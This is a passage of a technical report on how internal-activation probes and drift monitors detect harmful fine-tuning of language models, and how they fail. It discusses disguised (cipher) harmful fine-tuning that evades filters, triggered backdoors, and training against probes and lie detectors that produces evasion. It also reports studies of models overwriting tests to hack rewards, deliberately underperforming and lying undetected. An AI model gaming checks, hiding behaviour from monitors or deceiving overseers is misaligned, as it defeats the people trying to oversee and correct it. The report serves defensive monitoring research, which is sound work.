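| Original model | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| All scores fall by 4 | −1, 0, 1 | −5, −4, −3 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 50% |
| All scores rise by 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 50% |

Every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, so AUROC stays at 1. But the probe flags no requests after the scores fall and all of them after the scores rise.

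A shift like this needs no change in how the model distinguishes the requests. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the activations for every prompt, a linear probe's score becomes

z′ = w·(h + δ) + b = z + w·δ

and all the scores move by the same amount, w·δ. Real fine-tuning also changes the spread of the scores and moves some prompts more than others, which is why AUROC in the experiment fell somewhat instead of staying fixed.

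Lee and colleagues measured the movement by dividing the change in the average score by the standard deviation of the original scores. In the example, the average moves by 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the movement is about 1.9. Across their experiments, accuracy at the old threshold tended to be lower when the scores had moved more, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

The scores may have changed partly because the model had stopped refusing. Lee and colleagues read the activations at the last token, and Zhao and colleagues found the model's decision to refuse at the end of the prompt. A probe fitted there on a safety-trained model could pick up some of that decision along with the harmfulness of the request, in which case its scores would drop when the decision changed. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

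Ordinary model updates can also make a threshold unreliable, often by raising the false positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later public version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

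A check based on AUROC is therefore nearly useless for detecting the problem. In a comparison covering more layers, it caught 1.9% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim got much better results by rescoring stored harmless prompts in the new model and estimating the false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. In the first phase of their study, this method caught 91.8% of the bad cases and passed 89.8% of the others, without new labels.

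### Separable prompts are weak evidence of alignment

Lee and colleagues tested whether a high AUROC, which means harmful requests remain distinct inside the model, shows that the model has kept part of its safety training. They used three base models that had never had that training. At four depths in each base model and its safety-trained counterpart, they trained a fresh probe from scratch.

| | AUROC |
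| --- | --- |
| Words of the prompt only | 0.834–0.846 |
| Base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| Safety-trained models | 0.946–0.976 |

The safety-trained version scored higher in every pair, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. Most of the separability comes from pretraining, and much of that is available from the words alone. From an AUROC of 0.94 alone, a provider could not tell whether a model still refused harmful requests, had stopped refusing them, or had never refused them.

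Results from newly fitted probes look even more normal after harmful fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues trained three models on 300 harmful examples, then fitted new probes to each. In the late layers, the probes' AUROC stayed above 0.97, almost the same as before fine-tuning, while the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests.

A fresh probe can use whatever direction now works best, so a high score means only that the information is still present in linear form. As Tian and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the original safety mechanism is unchanged. A frozen probe that still ranks prompts well is stronger evidence of continuity, because the old direction must still carry some of the information.

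### Recalibrating on harmless prompts

Recalibration can at least partly fix the shifted threshold. It keeps the probe's weights and moves only its threshold, using the scores of harmless prompts in the fine-tuned model. In the example where all scores fell by 4, the harmless requests now score −5, −4 and −3. A new threshold of −2 separates them from the harmful requests, which score −1, 0 and 1, so accuracy returns to 100%. The provider can do this without harmful prompts or knowledge of the customer's data.

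Lee and colleagues tried it on four of their models. They scored 100 harmless prompts in the fine-tuned model and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, so that about 5% of harmless prompts would exceed it. They then tested the threshold on the other 100 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones.

Accuracy after recalibration ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. Two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so a probe that flagged everything would score 0.67, and the worst recalibrated probes did worse than that. With the old thresholds, accuracy had been as low as 0.33, the score of a probe that flags nothing. Recalibration helped in many cases but not all. On Llama 3.1, it raised accuracy in eight of 12 combinations of depth and training run and lowered it in four.

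Lee and colleagues had also fitted the probes on these same prompts, in the original model. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1, they used separate prompts for fitting, recalibrating and testing. Recalibration raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, from 0.602 to 0.713. The recalibrated probe flagged 4% to 9% of the harmless prompts, which implies it caught only about half of the harmful ones. On a model fine-tuned on harmless data, recalibration slightly lowered balanced accuracy at all four depths.

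The results are uneven because the scores of harmless prompts don't show where the harmful ones now score. Suppose that after fine-tuning the harmless prompts score −5, −4 and −3, and the harmful ones score −4.5, −3.5 and −1. The AUROC is then 6/9, or about 0.67. A threshold of −2 still produces no false alarms, but it catches only one of the three harmful requests. Shire and Kim's success with the same repair fits this explanation, because their updates had hardly changed the ranking of prompts. They restored the false positive rate almost exactly to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase.

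If a probe no longer scores harmful inputs above harmless ones, changing its threshold won't fix it. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives an example from models that take images as well as text, where the test inputs changed but the model did not. With a threshold recalibrated for a 5% false positive rate, the old probes caught 6% to 14% of harmful cases. Using the test labels to choose the threshold barely improved on that, while probes trained on the new kind of input caught 34% to 89%.

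Even a perfect recalibration would not show that the model refuses, because the procedure uses labels only for requests, not for the model's answers. On OLMo 2 7B, one of the six models, the recalibrated probe at the shallowest depth reached an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.97, although the same kind of fine-tuning had left the model refusing no more than 2% of harmful requests. Lee and colleagues say that their recalibration results do not measure restored refusal.

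A provider could instead monitor a signal more closely tied to refusal, such as the probability that the answer will start with one, but this can still miss harm. After another round of harmful fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues grouped 110 harmful requests by this probability. It was at least 0.9 for 32 requests, and the model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. The fine-tuned model still tended to start refusing these requests, but it often didn't follow through.

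### Using the surviving signal as an input filter

If the harmfulness signal outlasts refusal, the provider can use it to do what the model no longer does. Zhao and colleagues propose this under the name Latent Guard. It reads the activation h at the end of the instruction, compares it with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and averages the difference over the layers:

G = average of [cos(h, μ(harmful)) − cos(h, μ(harmless))]

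If a request has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the harmful average and 0.6 to the harmless average in every layer, its score is 0.2. Latent Guard flags any request that scores zero or more, and the provider can then cut off the model's response.

On Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 75% of harmful requests presented with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. They describe their classifier as robust to harmful fine-tuning because the signal it reads stays largely the same. Lee and colleagues' results are still a reason to check its threshold after fine-tuning, although their probes read a different position.

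Later tests were less favourable. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined 15 chat models that had not had harmful fine-tuning. They first confirmed the separation between harmfulness and refusal, using requests on which two models, A and B, disagree about whether to refuse. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's own refusals on those requests, and π(B) the same for B. Their measure is

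Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Π is 0 if both scores depend only on the request and rank requests identically. In that case, a score that is right for A 60% of the time, for example, must be right for B 40% of the time. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. The reading at the end of the instruction therefore depends little on the particular model's decision, as Zhao and colleagues had found.

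It was not very good at detecting harm, however. On familiar kinds of prompts the AUROC was at least 0.998, but on reworded ones the median fell to 0.62. To compare detectors fairly, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, which was about 4.5%:

| Detector | Harmful reworded prompts caught |
| --- | --- |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 23% |
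| Classifier using only the words | 24% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, end of prompt | 44% |

Matching the false positive rates probably explains much of the disagreement with the earlier comparison, since a detector can always catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. The reading at the end of the prompt mostly reflects the model's decision to refuse, even though it looks like the best choice in the table. After harmful fine-tuning, when the provider would need it, it might well fail along with that decision.

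For a model that has stopped refusing, a filter that catches 23% is still better than nothing. But because the filter assesses only the request, the provider could apply it to the original model's activations instead of the fine-tuned model's, so that no customer's training can shift the threshold. This requires one extra forward pass per request, without generating an answer. If the provider is running a second model anyway, though, a dedicated classifier such as Llama Guard 3 is a strong alternative. On these prompts, it caught considerably more than Latent Guard did at the end of the instruction.

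A filter that checks only requests cannot catch a model that gives harmful answers to innocent questions, as emergently misaligned models do. A low harmfulness score is correct for such questions, so the provider would also have to check the answers.

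## Disguised harmful fine-tuning and what probes can see of it

In most of the experiments so far, a provider had a good chance of finding the harm by asking the fine-tuned model enough ordinary questions. Encoded harmful fine-tuning removes that chance because the customer disguises the harm. In 2024, Halawi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service so that data filters and standard safety tests missed the harm, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

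Those checks covered the data and the model's answers but not its activations, so the claim that internal signals would also have looked normal is an untested inference. The strength of that inference depends largely on which inputs the provider uses to compute those signals.

### The coverage problem

A drift monitor such as trait-space monitoring runs a fixed set of prompts through every fine-tuned model. A normal reading bounds the model's average change on those prompts, but not its change on any other input.

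Suppose there are two groups of inputs. Fine-tuning moves the activations by 0.1 on ordinary inputs, as harmless training might, and by 5 on the unusual inputs that carry disguised requests. If a share q of the monitor's prompts comes from the unusual group, the average movement is

reading = (1 − q) × 0.1 + q × 5

A harmless model moves by 0.1 on both groups. With the alarm set at 0.5, the monitor gives these readings:

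| Unusual inputs among the prompts | Harmless model | Disguised harmful model | Alarm for the harmful model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.345 | No |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.59 | Yes |

Without the unusual inputs, the monitor gives the same reading for both models, and it would do so even if the movement on unusual inputs were 500 instead of 5. More ordinary prompts would only make the estimate of 0.1 more precise. A few unusual prompts may not be enough either, because a set of 115, the size Nghiem and colleagues used, would need ten to set off this alarm. A monitor that used the largest movement instead of the average would need only one unusual prompt, but the provider would still have to guess what kind of input to include.

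Fine-tuning can change a weight matrix's output a lot for some inputs and little or not at all for others. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives the relevant formula. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the matrix's output for an input activation a changes by ΔW·a. For example, if ΔW has rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), the output does not change for a = (1, 0), but for a = (0, 1) it changes by (3, 4), a distance of 5. The algebra doesn't show whether disguised harmful training has this selective effect.

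### Traces on ordinary prompts

A model's answers can depend on the input in this way even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding examples, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%.

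Further training on harmless conversations did not fully solve the problem. Models trained only on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues measured only the models' answers. Their results show that behavioural tests can miss misalignment if they leave out the prompts that trigger it, but not whether a drift monitor running on ordinary prompts would have detected the misalignment in these models.

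Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original may reveal what the fine-tuning was for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through each model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, although it could ask ten times as many questions.

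But the traces faded when the training data was more varied, and broad chat training left few or none. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent a theme that all its examples share. A customer's dataset may have no such theme. Also, none of the 33 models had been fine-tuned on encoded harmful data.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine disguised models in *Introspection Adapters*, all of which behaved normally on ordinary inputs. An introspection adapter is a small LoRA add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. The researchers trained one adapter across hundreds of models with known behaviours, none of which involved disguised text. They then attached it to each of the nine models, asked a fixed set of questions in plain language, and had a second system condense each model's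 answers into five guesses about its behaviour.

At least one of the five guesses was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one such run out of five. The adapter detected the loss of refusal but never reported the disguise. This is the best evidence here that disguised harmful training leaves something that a provider can detect without knowing the disguise. But it is far from a reliable test, because only 7% to 28% of individual answers described the behaviour correctly. A provider would also need to know how often the adapter reports the same behaviour in harmless models. The adapter reported another hidden behaviour, deliberate underperformance, in 33.0% of answers from models that had it and 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't.

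Another method, from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), searches for readable text that approximates the effect of fine-tuning a model on the disguised examples. It recovered harmful instructions on Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 4 31B. Neither this method nor the adapter is a drift monitor, so it remains untested whether a simple distance on ordinary prompts would rise for a model trained on such examples.

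### CIFR and its probe monitor

A provider can avoid much of the coverage problem by monitoring the model while the customer uses it. To exploit a disguise, the customer must eventually send a disguised request, so the monitor receives the input that a fixed set of prompts would lack. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) takes this approach. It introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), a collection of harmless and disguised harmful fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 70B, a large model chosen because smaller ones reasoned poorly with disguised text. The gap in reasoning performance between plain and disguised text narrowed as models grew, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

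The harmless fine-tunes cover general question answering, knowledge about proteins, and imitation of a stronger model. Each one receives both requests for its intended task and openly harmful requests, since a good monitor has to flag only the harmful ones. The benchmark also has seven harmful fine-tunes, each disguised in a different way.

The monitor is a linear probe that reads the last token of the input at layer 32. Other middle layers worked about as well. A function σ converts the probe's score, w·h + b, into a probability of harm. The important choice is the training data. Youstra and colleagues fitted a single probe on eight fine-tunes at once, four harmless and four disguised, which amounts to choosing w and b to minimise

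Σₘ Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, σ(w·hₘ(xᵢ) + b))

Here hₘ(xᵢ) is the activation that input xᵢ produces in fine-tune m, and yᵢ is 1 if the input is harmful and 0 otherwise. A probe fitted on one fine-tune could rely on a peculiarity of that model. The pooled probe must use a direction that works in all eight, which Youstra and colleagues consider the key to its success on new disguises.

They tested the probe on new prompts in the same eight fine-tunes, on harmless fine-tunes it had not seen, and on three unseen disguises. Two of these disguises belonged to families with other members in the training data, and one came from a new family. For comparison, they also tested three other monitors:

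- OpenAI's moderation classifier, which screens text for harmful content
- a separate Claude model that no customer had fine-tuned
- the fine-tuned model itself, which they asked to judge its own input

They told both language models to look out for disguised messages and gave them examples. All the test requests to the disguised fine-tunes were harmful, so accuracy on those requests is the detection rate.

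| Monitor | Average, seven disguises | Lowest, seven disguises | Average, three unseen disguises | Lowest, seven harmless fine-tunes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 99.4% | 96.8% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 96.4% | 87.4% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Separate Claude model | 89.5% | 45.8% | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| Moderation classifier | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 65.9% |

The headline figure of over 99% is an average over mostly disguises that the probe was trained on. On two of the three it was not trained on, both language models did slightly better than the probe. The probe was more consistent, since each language model did much worse on a couple of disguises. The fine-tuned model is also a poor judge in principle, because the customer's data could teach it to approve harmful requests. The separate model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

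Youstra and colleagues also describe the new family as the same general type of disguise as one in the training data, so it was not entirely new. The probe detected it 99.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% for an unseen disguise from a familiar family. With only three unseen disguises, it is hard to say how far the probe would generalise.

Even a low error rate could produce many false alarms for a customer who sends many requests. On the harmless fine-tune where the probe had its highest error rate, it would wrongly flag about 40 of every 10,000 requests if all its errors were false alarms.

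### Detecting the harm or the disguise

The benchmark cannot show whether the probe detects harmful content inside a disguise or only the disguise itself. Youstra and colleagues did not test harmless requests to the disguised models, because they had not settled what would count as harmless use of such a model. A probe that flagged openly harmful requests and everything in disguise would therefore get a perfect score.

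A company may have an honest reason to train a model on its own product codes or shorthand, and CIFR reports no false positive rate for such customers. Some providers might be happy to flag every disguised message anyway.

Another of its findings fits either explanation. After fitting the probe, Youstra and colleagues removed its direction from the activations, fitted another, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 directions separated harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly, and the results stayed above chance until about the 300th. They conclude that harmfulness occupies many directions, unlike refusal, for which Arditi and colleagues found a single direction. But a disguise that changes most of the text could also leave signs in many directions.

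In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that probes can detect the content. They fitted probes on the original Llama 3.1 8B to detect conversations about biological weapons, then applied them unchanged to disguised versions of test conversations. Across five disguises and four types of probe, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67. After fine-tuning taught the model to understand each disguise, the same probes' AUROC on the same kind of text rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. Only the model's understanding had changed, so the probes seem to respond to what the text means.

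The low scores also rule out running the filter on the original model, a remedy for shifting thresholds that would have kept customers' training from affecting the filter. The original model has not learned the disguise, so its activations contain little information about the request. The provider has to read the activations of the customer's fine-tuned model instead.

These results seem to conflict with a finding from CIFR. When Youstra and colleagues trained their probe only on plain text, it detected little of the harm in unseen disguises, and adding one family of disguises to the training data improved it greatly, whereas He and colleagues did not need such examples. Part of the explanation may be that He and colleagues report AUROC, while CIFR reports accuracy at a fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a threshold unreliable while leaving the ranking mostly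 intact. If that happened here, the plain-text probe in CIFR might have needed a new threshold more than new training data.

He and colleagues also used different probes, which read every token and combined activations from all layers. The probes' training data already included jailbreaks that obscure harmful content in other ways. The test was narrower, covering one kind of harm, and the fine-tuning taught the model to understand disguised text without training it on harmful answers. The result therefore doesn't show how the same probes would perform after fine-tuning that also included encoded harmful answers.

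### Drift signals, trained probes and customers who adapt

Besides its limited coverage, a drift signal may also fail on the right inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan tested five models that complied with harmful requests only when a secret trigger was present. At a false positive rate of 2%, measuring the size of the activation difference caught 97% and 96% of the prompts containing the trigger on two of the models, but only 52%, 20% and 12% on the others. The activations in those three models had moved, but the movement did not stand out enough from that on ordinary inputs.

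Their own method does better. It finds the directions in which the weight change, ΔW, most affects a layer's output, records how strongly ordinary conversations activate them, and flags any input that falls outside that range. On the same five models, it caught 98.7% to 100% of the prompts, with a false positive rate below 2%. Across a wider set of nine training set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the model's responses in eight and 67% in the ninth. It needs no examples of the hidden behaviour, so it may help against new disguises, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not test it on encoded harmful fine-tuning. Using it to audit a model before release still leaves the coverage problem, because it can find only behaviour that appears in the conversations they run through it.

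A provider can compute a general drift signal before releasing the model, without any harmful examples, but a normal value is little evidence about inputs outside the prompt set. A probe trained on disguised examples targets a particular kind of content and runs on every request the customer sends. But the provider must keep running it for as long as the customer uses the model, and learns of the harm only when the customer first tries to exploit it. The probe's detection rate also depends on how closely the customer's disguise resembles those in its training data.

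A customer who knows about the probe might choose a disguise to evade it, or try to influence the activations through the training data. Neither group of researchers tested this. Youstra and colleagues list the lack of adaptive attacks among their limitations, along with incomplete coverage of harms and disguises, and He and colleagues say their tests assume a largely static attacker. In an experiment that tested this, the customer would know that a probe exists and adjust over several attempts, while the provider refitted the probe in response. The experiment would also need disguises that work differently from those in CIFR. Davies and colleagues reported one such kind in 2025, and Youstra and colleagues left the question of whether their probe can detect it to future work.

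## Why a signal loses information once training optimises it

How much a provider learns from a passed check depends on how often unsafe models pass it, compared with how often safe ones do. Training a model to pass the check can raise the pass rate of unsafe models.

### What a passed check is worth

Let "pass" mean that an internal signal stays within the bounds the provider has set. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives

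P(unsafe | pass) / P(safe | pass) = [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] × [P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 0.1, a pass cuts the odds of harm to a tenth of what they were, and if it is 1, a pass doesn't change them.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000 fine-tuning runs, of which 100 produce an unsafe model. Of the 900 safe runs, 95% pass, or 855. The table varies the share of unsafe runs that pass:

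| Unsafe runs that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm after a pass | Chance of harm after a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |

When 90% of unsafe runs pass, a pass lowers the estimated chance of harm only from 10% to 9.5%. A failure is also much weaker evidence of harm, because 45 of the 55 failing runs are now false alarms.

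The ratio can exceed 1, in which case a pass is evidence against the model. The post *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives the example of rewarding a model for confessing very few mistakes. A mostly well-behaved model that admits its small faults might earn less reward than a dishonest one that never admits any.

A provider has to estimate these rates from earlier runs, and the estimates may be wrong if training changes. The 1.8% miss rate that Nghiem and colleagues measured comes from runs in which nothing held the trait readings steady. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the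 tests, and penalised it whenever the detector fired. They also simulated detectors by randomly flipping the true labels until 70% or 90% were right. These matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. A real detector's errors usually have a pattern that training can exploit, which random errors lack.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure M can break its relationship with a goal G. Here M is the internal signal and G is safety.

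In the regressional variant, M equals G plus noise, so choosing a high M partly means choosing lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when both parts follow a normal distribution:

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

If safety and the signal's errors vary equally, a model that scores 2 points above average on the signal is on average only 1 point safer. This problem is fairly mild as long as a higher score still goes with a safer model, which depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, higher scores go with less safe models among the top scorers. Most of those scores are then high because of an error.

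The extremal variant occurs when optimisation moves a system to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a training constraint may push activations into regions not covered by the original model's activations, on which the probe was fitted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behaviour can change sharply.

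Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. In the version most relevant here, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone changes the measure directly without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters grades without teaching anything. A penalty on a probe score can work this way if it changes the activations the probe reads but harmful behaviour depends on something else.

The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals, such as a customer who disguises harmful data. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has no goals, so a provider's own constraint can fail without any adversary. The regressional and extremal variants can arise without an intervention, when a provider only selects among finished models.

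### Over-optimisation in earlier experiments

Many measurements of these effects come from reward models, which are networks that predict how much people would like an answer. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores from the large model rose and then fell, even though the scores from the smaller models kept improving.

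One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The large model's score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and α and β are fitted constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more data to train them on both reduced the damage. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

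Best-of-n sampling doesn't change any weights. Picking the top score from enough candidates can therefore over-optimise a measure without any training.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied much simpler problems, such as moving around a grid, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. In 19.3% of their experiments, optimising an imperfect reward harder eventually lowered the true reward. This was less likely when the two rewards were similar.

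They explain this geometrically. At first, the direction that improves the imperfect reward usually improves the true one too. Once the system reaches a limit on what it can do, it has to move along that limit, and the direction that still raises the imperfect reward may lower the true one. A rule for stopping early prevented every such drop, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the problem.

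### Free dimensions

A training constraint usually covers a few numbers, while fine-tuning can change a great many. The rank-16 LoRA correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers. For a small change Δθ in those numbers, k signals stay fixed if

J Δθ = 0

where J has one row per signal and records how strongly each signal responds to each trainable number. These are k equations in 131,072 unknowns, so at least 131,072 − k independent directions remain free. Fixing all seven trait readings leaves 131,065. Fixing the entire average activation at one layer, which is 4,096 numbers, still leaves 126,976, and a real adapter covers many matrices.

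Activations can also change without changing the score. In the probe example from the start of the report, h = (2, −1, 3) had a score of 2. The activation (4, −2, 3) also scores 2, although it is about 2.2 away. A constraint that only keeps a score below some bound allows even more activations. The probe penalty in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) pushes activations into a region but does not determine where in that region they end up.

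Counting dimensions shows only that training has room to get around a constraint. Many of the free directions don't affect safety, and others would just degrade the model. Whether training gets around the constraint depends on where the customer's data pushes the weights. Suppose the data pushes two weights by (3, 4), and the constraint blocks all movement in the first. Training can still move the second by 4, which is 80% of the length of the original push. The constraint therefore prevents harm that depends only on the first weight but has no effect on harm that depends only on the second.

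Restricting overall distance does not fully remove this problem because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. According to Karwowski and colleagues, more general theoretical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimising a measure that omits some relevant features can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions.

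### Gradient, reward and selection pressure

The provider can put a signal to use in ways that differ a lot in how hard they push on it. A differentiable penalty pushes hardest. For a probe whose score z is positive for harmful activations, the training loss could be

L(θ) = L(customer data) + λ × max(0, 1 + z(h))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero once z falls to −1. At z = 2 it is 3λ, and the gradient passes through the probe into the model. Since z = w·h + b, the gradient of z with respect to the activation is w itself, so every update includes the exact direction in which to move the activation. In the example, w has length 1.5, so moving the activation by 3/1.5 = 2 is enough to remove the penalty. Nothing in the formula requires the model's answer to change.

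In reinforcement learning the score can instead be part of the reward, so that training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, write the quantity to maximise as

J = R(y, x) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and β sets how strongly the KL penalty holds them together. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model for this objective is the original one with its answers reweighted:

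π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(y, x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a short proof that also covers sequences of actions.)

Cundy and Gleave set the reward at 1 for a true answer, −1 for a lie that the detector catches and 2 for a lie that it misses. The example below uses these rewards with invented starting probabilities.

| Answer | Reward | Original model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.2 |
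| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 1 | 60% | 88.2% | 28.8% |
| Lie, caught | −1 | 39% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Lie, missed | 2 | 1% | 4.0% | 71.2% |

At the optimum of training, a model with a strong KL penalty is mostly truthful, while with a weak penalty the rare lies that the detector misses become common. A real training run may stop well short of this optimum, because it can only reinforce answers that the model actually produces, and the model may never produce these lies if they are very rare.

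Evidence conflicts on whether a probe stays reliable when its score affects training only through the reward. This might degrade the probe less than passing a gradient through it, because the reward gives no direct information about which way to move the activations. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work in which a probe stayed largely reliable as long as no gradient passed through it, but Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty shifted activations away from a probe. One safeguard is to read the score from the original model while it processes the new model's answers, much as *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses the original model's features to grade answers. The new model can then influence the score only through its text. This would be a poor defence against encoded harmful fine-tuning, however, because the original model may be unable to decode the text.

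Selection is the gentlest option. The provider trains without using the signal, checks each finished model once, and discards those that fail. If p(θ) is the probability that training produces model θ, then among the models that pass it becomes

p(θ | pass) = p(θ) / P(pass)

Ordinary training would have produced every model that passes anyway, so the likelihood ratio keeps the value the provider measured on comparable earlier runs. The chance of harm in the first example therefore stays at 1.2%.

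### Training against a detector or validating against it

Matt MacDermott builds on this difference in the post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. He imagines developers with a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned AI. Their test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails it is close in weight space to a misaligned model that passes.

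If the developers penalise failure during training, MacDermott expects a passing model to be aligned only about 10% of the time, because training turns models that would have failed into models that narrowly pass. If they instead discard each failure and try another random idea, a passing model is aligned 50% of the time. Aligned models that pass make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all attempts, and misaligned models that pass make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but he acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave.

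He compares this to looking for a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a phrase will probably work, but if you advertise the phrase and the prize in advance, you will probably end up paying someone who looked up the translation.

The argument needs a fresh idea for every attempt, and a fine-tuning provider rarely has one. The customer's dataset stays the same, and the provider just trains on it again with a new random seed or learning rate. Assume, again for illustration, that the dataset alone decides whether the model is unsafe, and that the check makes its mistakes independently on each run. An unsafe dataset that passes 10% of the time gets at least one pass in n attempts with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

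| Attempts allowed | Unsafe datasets that get a pass | Chance of harm after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 88% | 8.9% |

With enough retries, nearly every dataset passes and the chance of harm returns to 10%, even though nobody has trained on the signal. The provider can avoid this mistake by recording failures. Under the same assumptions, a pass that follows one failure leaves a 17% chance of harm, compared with 10% before any check. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes a similar point about MacDermott's list. The ideas on the list probably come from the same community and share its mistakes, so each failure should lower the developers' confidence in the remaining ideas too.

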